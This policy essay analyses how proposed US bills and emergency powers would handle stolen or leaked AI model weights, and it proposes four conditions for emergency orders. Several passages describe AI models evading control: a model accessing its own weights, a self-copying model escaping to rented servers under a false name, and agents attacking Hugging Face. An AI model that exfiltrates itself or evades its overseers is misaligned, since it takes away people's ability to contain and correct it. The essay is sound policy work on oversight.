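For the largest developers, a report could also lead to an investigation. After a critical safety incident, a Commerce Department official could require an extra assessment by a licensed outside body with access to the company's records, staff and systems. This applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, but a smaller company may have weaker security and a model that is just as dangerous.

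The July text would also have barred states from imposing their own reporting duties on developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. Supporters wanted a single national standard. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Scott Peters, one of the bill's sponsors, contrasted that with a patchwork of fifty state laws.

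Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bill would override state laws at once, while the private market for assessing developers would take years to set up. That is a serious objection to the bill as a whole, but on stolen weights the federal duty would have been stricter than the California and New York rules it would have replaced.

### Could a theft be an "imminent catastrophic risk"?

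The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model if that work presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

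- giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Suppose criminals steal a model that can attack an electricity grid. The model could help with a cyber weapon, and a long regional blackout could plausibly pass the bill's threshold for deaths or damage. If an open-weight model already gave the same help, the developer would argue that this help was publicly available. The Secretary could answer that the bill's separate exclusion for public information does not apply when the only other source is an AI model. The bill does not settle the dispute, so a court might have to decide how much the marginal risk matters.

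The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so a present risk qualifies even if the catastrophe itself is not close. If a criminal group steals a working copy of a model, the risk is arguably present from the day of the theft. A judge might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and expect some sign of an attack.

The definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's storage of a model, but the power to issue orders does not. A developer that stores its weights carelessly may therefore create a catastrophic risk, yet the Secretary can issue orders only if the danger comes from the developer's own development, deployment or internal use of the model. After a theft, most of the danger comes from the thief's copy, and the theft does not count as deployment because the developer did not make the model available to anyone.

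The Secretary would have a better case if the developer's network were still insecure, because continuing to train a stronger model there could expose a second set of weights to the same intruder. The bill lets an order depend on "specified safeguards or security measures", so the Secretary could suspend the training until the company had fixed its security. A theft alone is probably insufficient, but a theft combined with a dangerous capability and a continuing security failure might justify an order to prevent another theft.

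To act quickly, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without warning the developer if there was no time. The order would last up to 45 days. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings. These limits would have addressed some of the complaints about the June 2026 export order.

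### Orders that stop at the developer

Even a lawful order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted in concert with them. It would not bind a thief, or a cloud company that unknowingly rents machines to the thief, because neither acts in concert with the developer.

The order would normally extend to altered versions of the model, including fine-tuned and compressed ones, and to new models trained largely on its outputs. Because this rule covers more models but not more people, it would mainly prevent the developer from offering the same model under another name, and would not extend the order to criminals who had modified a stolen copy.

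The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency section the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. After a theft, a president could not avoid the Act's definition by declaring a national emergency and suspending the hosted model on that ground. The restriction protects only developers, so the police could still pursue the thief under ordinary criminal law.

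The emergency power fits a planned open release better. Deployment includes making a model available for others to copy, so publishing the weights counts. If publication presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could forbid it beforehand, and the order could also bind a website that had agreed to host the file. Without such an order, the developer would not need permission. It would have to publish a report on the model and its risks, but could do so at the same time as the weights. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the bill let the developer decide whether to release a seriously threatening model.

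### A trigger for models that take their own weights

Of the three House bills, the AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to having a proliferation trigger. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop running a model, cut off users or shut it down after a "covered incident". Covered incidents include loss-of-control scenarios, and the bill's examples of these include a model that gains access to its own weights without authorisation. The bill does not require that anyone be hurt or that the model copy the weights.

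The list does not include theft by people, so an intruder who took the same weights would not cause a covered incident by doing so. The bill might apply if criminals later used the stolen model to kill ten people or do $100 million of damage. It covers harmful conduct that is "unintended by a developer or operator", and the developer would not have intended the attack. But the criminals operating the model would have intended it, so the wording is open to dispute. If the bill does cover such attacks, theft by people would fall under it only once the stolen model caused that harm, while exfiltration by a model would fall under it earlier.

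The sponsors' stated reasons explain much of this difference. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, the bill addresses the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the government's "awkward" use of export law to shut down two Anthropic models. Neither event involved stolen weights. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) also presents the bill as following the attack. But the printed text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the attack cannot have prompted the bill's original wording.

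The same incident led Representative Suhas Subramanyam to push for the FRONTIER Act to cover containment, and he wanted a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Legislators have seen several public examples of models getting out of control but no confirmed theft of a leading model's complete weights, which may be why human theft gets less attention in their emergency powers.

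The bill's remedies would work well if the company caught the model before it copied anything, but would do much less once the model had placed a copy on rented machines under a false name. Orders go to the "covered entity at issue", defined as a company that offers the technology to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. A small cloud provider that hosted the escaped copy would fall outside that definition. It is also unclear whether the bill would cover an incident involving an unreleased model, such as the self-copying model in Mengesha and colleagues' planning example.

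A company under an order would have to preserve the weights and its operating records, which could help investigators work out what had escaped. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day. These are strong powers over a hosted model, but a government that may have to order an immediate shutdown needs to hear about an incident sooner than the 15-day reporting deadline requires.

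### Reporting without the fear of a shutdown

Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who joined Lieu in introducing the Kill Switch Act, also wrote the AI Incident Reporting Act, which does cover theft by people. A developer would have to report unauthorised access to weights, theft of weights, and any attempted theft that it thought had a credible prospect of success. It would also have to report a model's own attempts to send its weights outside a testing environment. Together, the two bills would require developers to report human theft and allow officials to stop a model's unauthorised access to its own weights.

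The Secretary of Commerce would decide in advance which models the reporting rules cover, using thresholds based on capability or other measures of risk. Officials could then respond to a loss more easily, because they would already have reason to think a covered model was dangerous. The thresholds would also exclude thousands of harmless models. But they could fall out of date, and the bill gives the Secretary 180 days to set the first ones.

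A developer would also have to report certain dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help non-experts make biological weapons. The bill therefore has a capability trigger and a proliferation trigger for the same mild response, a report to the government. The government would receive a report on the hypothetical grid model's capabilities in March and another on its theft in May, if the developer had noticed both.

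Near misses also count when only luck prevented a serious incident. A developer that found its weights on an unprotected server might have to report it even if nobody had taken them. US nuclear rules contain a similar requirement.

Moran's bill defines weights more narrowly than the FRONTIER Act does, requiring that the stolen material be enough to reproduce the model or use it. Under that definition, the unauthorised access to incomplete weights at Fireworks AI in November 2026 might not qualify as theft, though it could still count as an attempt. The FRONTIER Act treats a single numerical parameter as a model weight, so an incomplete set would count. Both bills place the reporting duty on developers, not on companies that only store or run a model for them, so a developer may have nothing to report until its partner tells it about a breach.

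Moran's bill also reduces the incentive to conceal a theft. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and governments could not use its contents to regulate the developer or take enforcement action. However, agencies could still use the information to prevent a threat to national security or public safety, and a court could hold the developer liable based on evidence from other sources.

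These provisions might conflict after a serious theft. Suppose a report shows that the intruder still has access to the developer's network, and officials want the company to suspend training. They could describe the order as preventing a threat, while the company could call it regulation based on a protected report. The bill gives officials no power to suspend a model, so they would need another law, and the dispute would probably begin over whether one applies.

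### The stronger proposals of late 2026

Congress did not act quickly on the summer's proposals. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later (Targeted News Service). The same day, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

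*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a large change from the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. The comparison describes when the government could intervene, but not how the proposals treat stolen weights.

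MONITOR would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. If "release" includes publishing the weights, officials could block an open release before it happened. This would be a licensing requirement triggered by a model's capability. It would do little to prevent theft, because it would govern releases by developers, and someone could steal the weights while an application was pending.

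The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Officials could then assess a stolen model faster, since they might already have tested it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes mandatory incident reporting and an emergency power to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger".

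This emergency standard requires danger, not loss of control, so a stolen model could meet it if officials believed the thief was about to use it. But if the detailed text allows orders only to developers, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act does, the Secretary could again find a danger but have no power to issue orders to the thief.

Hashim and colleagues point out that the Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to begin. Until the testing rules took effect, the government could halt a model without the evaluations meant to show which models are dangerous. After a theft in that period, officials might have to rely on whatever tests the developer had chosen to run.

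## What could a government do after the trigger, and how should it be worded?

Legislators have written more about when officials may act than about what they could do about a stolen copy of a model. The actions should be worked out first, because a trigger is useful only if it lets a government do something that would work less well later.

### Plans and exercises since 2024

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to plan for the theft of weights. In one scenario, an American developer pauses work on a powerful unreleased model because its safeguards are not ready. A foreign state steals the weights with an insider's help and continues the work without safeguards, so it may lose control of the model or use it for attacks.

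In another scenario, a developer loses control of its own model. Wasil and colleagues list steps for the first 48 hours: halt development, secure the weights, and bring AI and national security experts together. For the theft scenario, they list only ways to prevent it, because they think a government has few options once weights have spread. They are right that prevention is worth more, but some of the remaining options are still worth having. For emergencies in general, they recommend written plans with agreed triggers, contact lists for AI companies and computing providers, and regular drills, which would help with those options too.

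Governments have begun to prepare for AI emergencies. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held a four-hour exercise with more than 50 experts in June 2024, and a second exercise tested a draft playbook for AI security incidents, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, though *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes that much of the technical work remains. Other American exercises have simulated an attack by rogue AI agents (RAND's *Infinite Potential*) and Chinese cyberattacks during a crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). None of these exercises appears to have been about stolen or leaked weights,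 and in July 2026 *AI Security Priorities* still called for exercises that simulate model theft.

Three European exercises came closer. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France where senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the first round, criminals used a fictional state-backed model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. In the second, a competitor released an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards, so the ministers could no longer influence the problem through FlowGPT's developer. The officials spent time debating whether they were in a crisis, and afterwards wanted thresholds agreed in advance. They also had no survey of which critical systems were most exposed, so they could not decide whom to help first.

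A government that has not prepared may be unable to improvise a response. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities against a set of AI crises and judged that 12 would usually need preparation. They judged mobilising institutions to be useful in the widest range of crises but decisive in only 4%, while containing a model already in use was decisive in 32%. These percentages are only illustrative, because the researchers did the rating themselves, with at most two ratings for each judgement.

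### The first hours and days

The government should first have the developer, and any cloud company involved, preserve their records, because evidence disappears quickly as companies overwrite their logs and thieves delete rented servers. The developer should also cut off the thief's access by cancelling passwords, blocking large transfers and isolating the affected machines. Leaving access open is a bad idea while the weights are being copied, although investigators sometimes prefer to do so in order to watch an intruder.

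If the records lead to a rented server, police can seize it or delete the file remotely. In April 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to remove hackers' software from hundreds of American computers, and in most cases did so before the owners knew. Investigators normally copy a seized disk to preserve the evidence, but copying a disk that holds model weights would create another set of them. They could instead lock the disk away and work from the access records and a digital fingerprint of the file.

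The government needs to warn allies early, because the server holding the weights may be in their territory and their own networks may be at risk. The officials in the European exercises disagreed about whether to tell only trusted partners or share information widely, even with potential adversaries. Telling only trusted partners makes sense while police are still chasing a single copy, but once the file is public, it makes sense to warn everyone. Chatham House recommends protocols that international organisations can activate in a crisis without waiting for states to agree on a treaty.

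### The following weeks

If the model is good at hacking, the urgent task is to repair the flaws it can find. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and a working attack fell from 23 days in 2025 to 20 hours by April 2026. Yet in a survey it cites, only 15% of organisations running industrial equipment installed patches at least monthly. A rushed patch can make things worse if attackers study it before hospitals and utilities have installed it. Governments can reduce this risk by helping the most exposed organisations prepare before the software maker publishes the patch.

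Defenders also need the model, since it will find many of the same flaws as the thief's copy. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, is a possible template. According to IAPS, it appeared to leave out major makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric. Its launch partners were mainly large technology firms, and Anthropic had not named all the other participants, so outsiders could not tell how much of the $100 million in usage credits went to open-source maintainers. A government could decide in advance which neglected suppliers and volunteer-run software projects should get access first.

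If the model has dangerous biological abilities, companies that make DNA could hold unusual orders for a few days and check them by hand. In a third scenario, Wasil and colleagues imagine a model that helps people order material for pathogens unlike the ones screeners know. Checking the sequence alone may not be enough then, so the companies would also have to check buyers more closely.

Large computing providers could watch for the stolen model. They could identify an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but a thief can prevent a match by encrypting the file or changing one number in it. Providers could also look for new customers who rent many advanced chips and whose identities are doubtful. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to controls on a whole data centre, such as switching off its chips, but say that software for monitoring what customers run lacks even a working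 prototype. Providers would therefore catch careless thieves but miss anyone who owns suitable machines.

### Later measures and the law

Officials can impose sanctions or prosecute only once they know who was responsible. Neither brings the weights back, but both may deter future thefts. Prosecution works best against an insider whom the police can arrest, such as the former Google employee whom American prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets. Lasting defences, such as software with fewer flaws and permanent DNA screening, take years and belong in ordinary budgets and laws.

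In the United States, ordinary law covers a good deal of this.

| Action | What ordinary law allows | What may need emergency or new powers |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving evidence | An official request obliges a cloud company to keep an account's records for 90 days | Nothing |
| Removing known copies | Seizure or deletion with a warrant | Nothing at home; abroad, officials need the other country's help |
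| Speeding up patches | Orders to federal agencies and some regulated industries, such as pipelines | Orders to grid operators (after a presidential declaration) and to many other private organisations |
| Giving defenders the model | Agreement with the developer | Compelling a developer that refuses |
| Tightening DNA screening | Requests, and conditions on research funding | Compelling every company |
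| Watching computing providers | Warrants for particular accounts, and voluntary checks | A general search of customers' machines |
| Sanctions | An existing emergency declaration from 2015 covers foreign hackers who steal trade secrets | A new declaration for conduct outside it |
| Prosecution | Criminal law on hacking and trade secrets | Nothing |

Officials would therefore need emergency powers mainly to compel organizations that did not lose the weights, such as a hospital that has not installed a patch or a cloud company whose customers are mostly innocent.

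### Why not shut down the developer's service?

Suspending the hosted model would leave the thief's copy running. It would also take the model away from the people using it to repair flaws, just when an attacker first has the same abilities. It is still the most obvious order to give, since the developer is easy to find and will probably obey.

There are exceptions. If the intruder is still inside the developer's network, the developer may have to take some systems offline to get the intruder out. The thief might also study the weights to find ways around the hosted version's safeguards, and the developer might then need to restrict ordinary users' access while keeping the service open to defenders.

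According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience recommended that Britain have emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions, and restrict access to models. After a theft, the first two would usually be more useful than the third, because officials need to know what the stolen model can do and may need the developer to run it for hospitals and software makers.

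### A foreign state steals an unreleased model

Suppose a foreign intelligence service recruits an employee of an AI developer. On Monday the employee sends the weights of an unreleased model, which can break into well-defended networks, to a rented server in an allied country. The developer notices on Wednesday.

Containment matters most here. If the ally can freeze the server before the file leaves it, the government may have effectively undone the theft. If the file has already reached the foreign state, nobody will recover it, but the government can still try to stop anyone else from getting it. It can warn the state privately that the state will be held responsible for any further spread. It can also help the developer prevent a second theft, since the thief will want the next model and any special software needed to run this one.

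*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, warns that Chinese companies could distil a stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones. The stolen model's abilities might then spread even if the original file never left a government building, so officials should test new models from the suspected country for similar abilities. The article also warns that American officials might learn about a powerful internal model only after someone has stolen it. They would then lose days finding out what the model can do and whom to warn.

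A state that steals a model and wants to keep its copy secret may use it sparingly at first. This gives defenders some time, but the most likely targets still need to be warned. Confidential warnings would serve them better than a public declaration, which might lead the thieves to move the copy while police are still tracing it.

### A model appears on file-sharing sites

Suppose somebody posts the weights of a hosted model on public file-sharing sites on a Friday evening, and the model is better at hacking than any open-weight model. The developer can confirm within hours that the file is genuine, but by Monday thousands of people have it.

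Police should still look for the person who leaked the file, and websites should still take it down, which may slow casual users. But neither step will do much to protect a hospital with old software, so the government should spend most of its effort over the weekend on defence. It should ask the developer to give software makers, hospitals and utilities access to the hosted model, and it should tell each of them which repairs to make first. The officials in the European exercises found this kind of practical advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings.

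Defenders have a small head start because the hosted model is already running, while many people who downloaded the file must still find enough chips and get the software to work. A government that spends the first week negotiating with websites over removal will use up most of that head start.

### Four conditions for an emergency order

A workable rule would have to permit useful orders in both cases without turning every leak into an emergency. One candidate would allow an emergency order only if all four of these conditions hold:

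1. **Danger:** there is credible evidence that the model has a dangerous capability once somebody removes its safeguards.
2. **Lost control:** there is credible evidence that the weights have reached someone whom neither the developer nor the government controls.
3. **No equivalent:** before the loss, no model with a similar dangerous capability was freely available at a similar cost.
4. **Urgency:** the government can name a specific action that would reduce the danger, and whose value would fall with delay.

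The danger condition excludes nearly all of the open models on Hugging Face and would have excluded LLaMA in 2023. To show in time that a model meets the condition, evaluators would have to test it without its safeguards before any loss of its weights.

A trigger based on lost control of the weights would not cover distillation or the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, because the developer kept control of the weights in both cases. Suspicion of theft alone would justify private inquiries but not an emergency order. A planned open release would not qualify until the developer published the weights, so a government that wanted to prevent one would need a separate review before release.

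The condition on equivalents excludes the theft of a model no more dangerous than one that anybody can download. It needs the words "before the loss" because a publicly leaked file would otherwise count as its own freely available equivalent, and the rule would not cover the leak. The drawback is that many small increases in danger could each fall outside the rule, and governments would have to deal with the total through ordinary policy.

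Urgency is the strictest condition. Suppose 10,000 hospital machines have flaws that a leaked model can exploit, and attacks begin after two weeks. If owners repair 2% of the remaining machines each day, about 7,500 will still be vulnerable when the attacks begin. An immediate order that raises the rate to 10% would leave about 2,300, while the same order a week later would leave about 4,200. The patching order meets the condition because delay would leave more machines vulnerable. Suspending the developer's service would not meet it, because about 7,500 machines would still be vulnerable whenever the suspension began, or more if the hospitals were using the service to find the flaws.

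In the foreign-state case, the model would meet the danger condition if the developer had tested it properly. The transfer records would show the loss of control, and no equivalent model is public. Freezing the server is urgent, but ordinary law in the allied country probably allows it. An emergency order might be justified if investigators believed that the thieves had moved the file to one of several American cloud companies and the companies refused to look for it. The order should cover only those companies and last only days. If the developer discovered the theft a year later, an order to search for the file would probably fail the urgency test, but an order to repair critical networks might still pass it.

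The public leak easily meets the first three conditions if somebody has tested the model. An order to install patches would also meet the fourth. An order to remove the file from websites would be hard to justify after the first few hours, and an order to suspend the hosted service would fail the test. Because the test applies to each order separately, officials do not gain general powers for as long as they call the situation an emergency.

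### Would the emergency ever end?

Since the copies are permanent, an emergency based on their existence could be permanent too. Gomez and colleagues describe a similar problem with continuous harms, which always meet the conditions for escalating an incident and so make escalation meaningless. Under American law, a national emergency lapses each year unless the president renews it, but the one President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

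An expiry date is not enough if renewal is a formality. The American law on electricity emergencies is a better model. Once the president declares that an attack on the grid is under way or imminent, the energy secretary can issue emergency orders, but each expires within 15 days. To reissue one, the secretary needs a new written determination from the president that the emergency continues or that the measure is still required. British emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, and Parliament must approve them within seven days of receiving them.

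An order about lost weights could last 30 days. To renew it, officials would have to present new evidence that the danger was still serious, that the action named in the order was unfinished, and that the order had achieved something. The law should state that the survival of copies is not a ground for renewal, because officials could truthfully give that reason forever.

The emergency should end when defences are in place. The developer still has the original weights, so evaluators can test those defences against the same model the thief has. A government might, for example, end the order once 95% of listed hospitals and utilities had installed the security patches and the model, without safeguards, had failed to break into a sample of their networks. The evaluators should also test versions with further training, since the thief may have improved the copy. The government should not wait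 until every flaw is fixed, because a capable model will keep finding new ones.

Officials would keep tracking attacks made with the stolen model after the order ended. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banks, which compare fraud losses with a normal level and respond when losses rise far above it. A sudden rise in attacks could justify a new order, while police would handle a steady low level.

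Biology is harder, because defences could take years. An emergency should not last until someone has developed a vaccine for every pathogen the model could help make. The law could set a limit of perhaps 180 days, after which the legislature would either pass permanent rules on DNA screening or let the order lapse. That might end a useful measure too early, but elected legislators should decide whether a restriction that lasts for years is justified.

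### Theft as a pretext

A government could also use a real theft as an excuse to punish a company it dislikes or to restrict unrelated open models. Lawfare warns that officials who improvise in a crisis tend to overreach. It notes that after Mythos Preview appeared, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested that developers should have to prove models safe before release, as drug companies do with medicines.

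The rules that keep an emergency from becoming permanent also make such abuse harder. An official who wanted to suspend a disliked developer would have to explain how this would reduce the danger from the stolen copy, and usually couldn't. The order would expire unless the official produced new evidence. A court should be able to review the order within days, and the judge should see any secret intelligence. An independent evaluator should check the claim that the model is dangerous. But judges often defer to governments on national security, and a company can lose customers before a court rules, so a developer should receive compensation if the stated grounds turn out to be false.

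Officials might also wrongly decline to use the power. In the European exercises, the state had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and harming a national asset. A government in that position might play down a theft and not warn hospitals. The four conditions cannot prevent this if only the developer and a minister who wants to protect the company know about the theft. Reports of stolen weights should therefore also go to a legislative committee or another body that can ask why the government has not acted.
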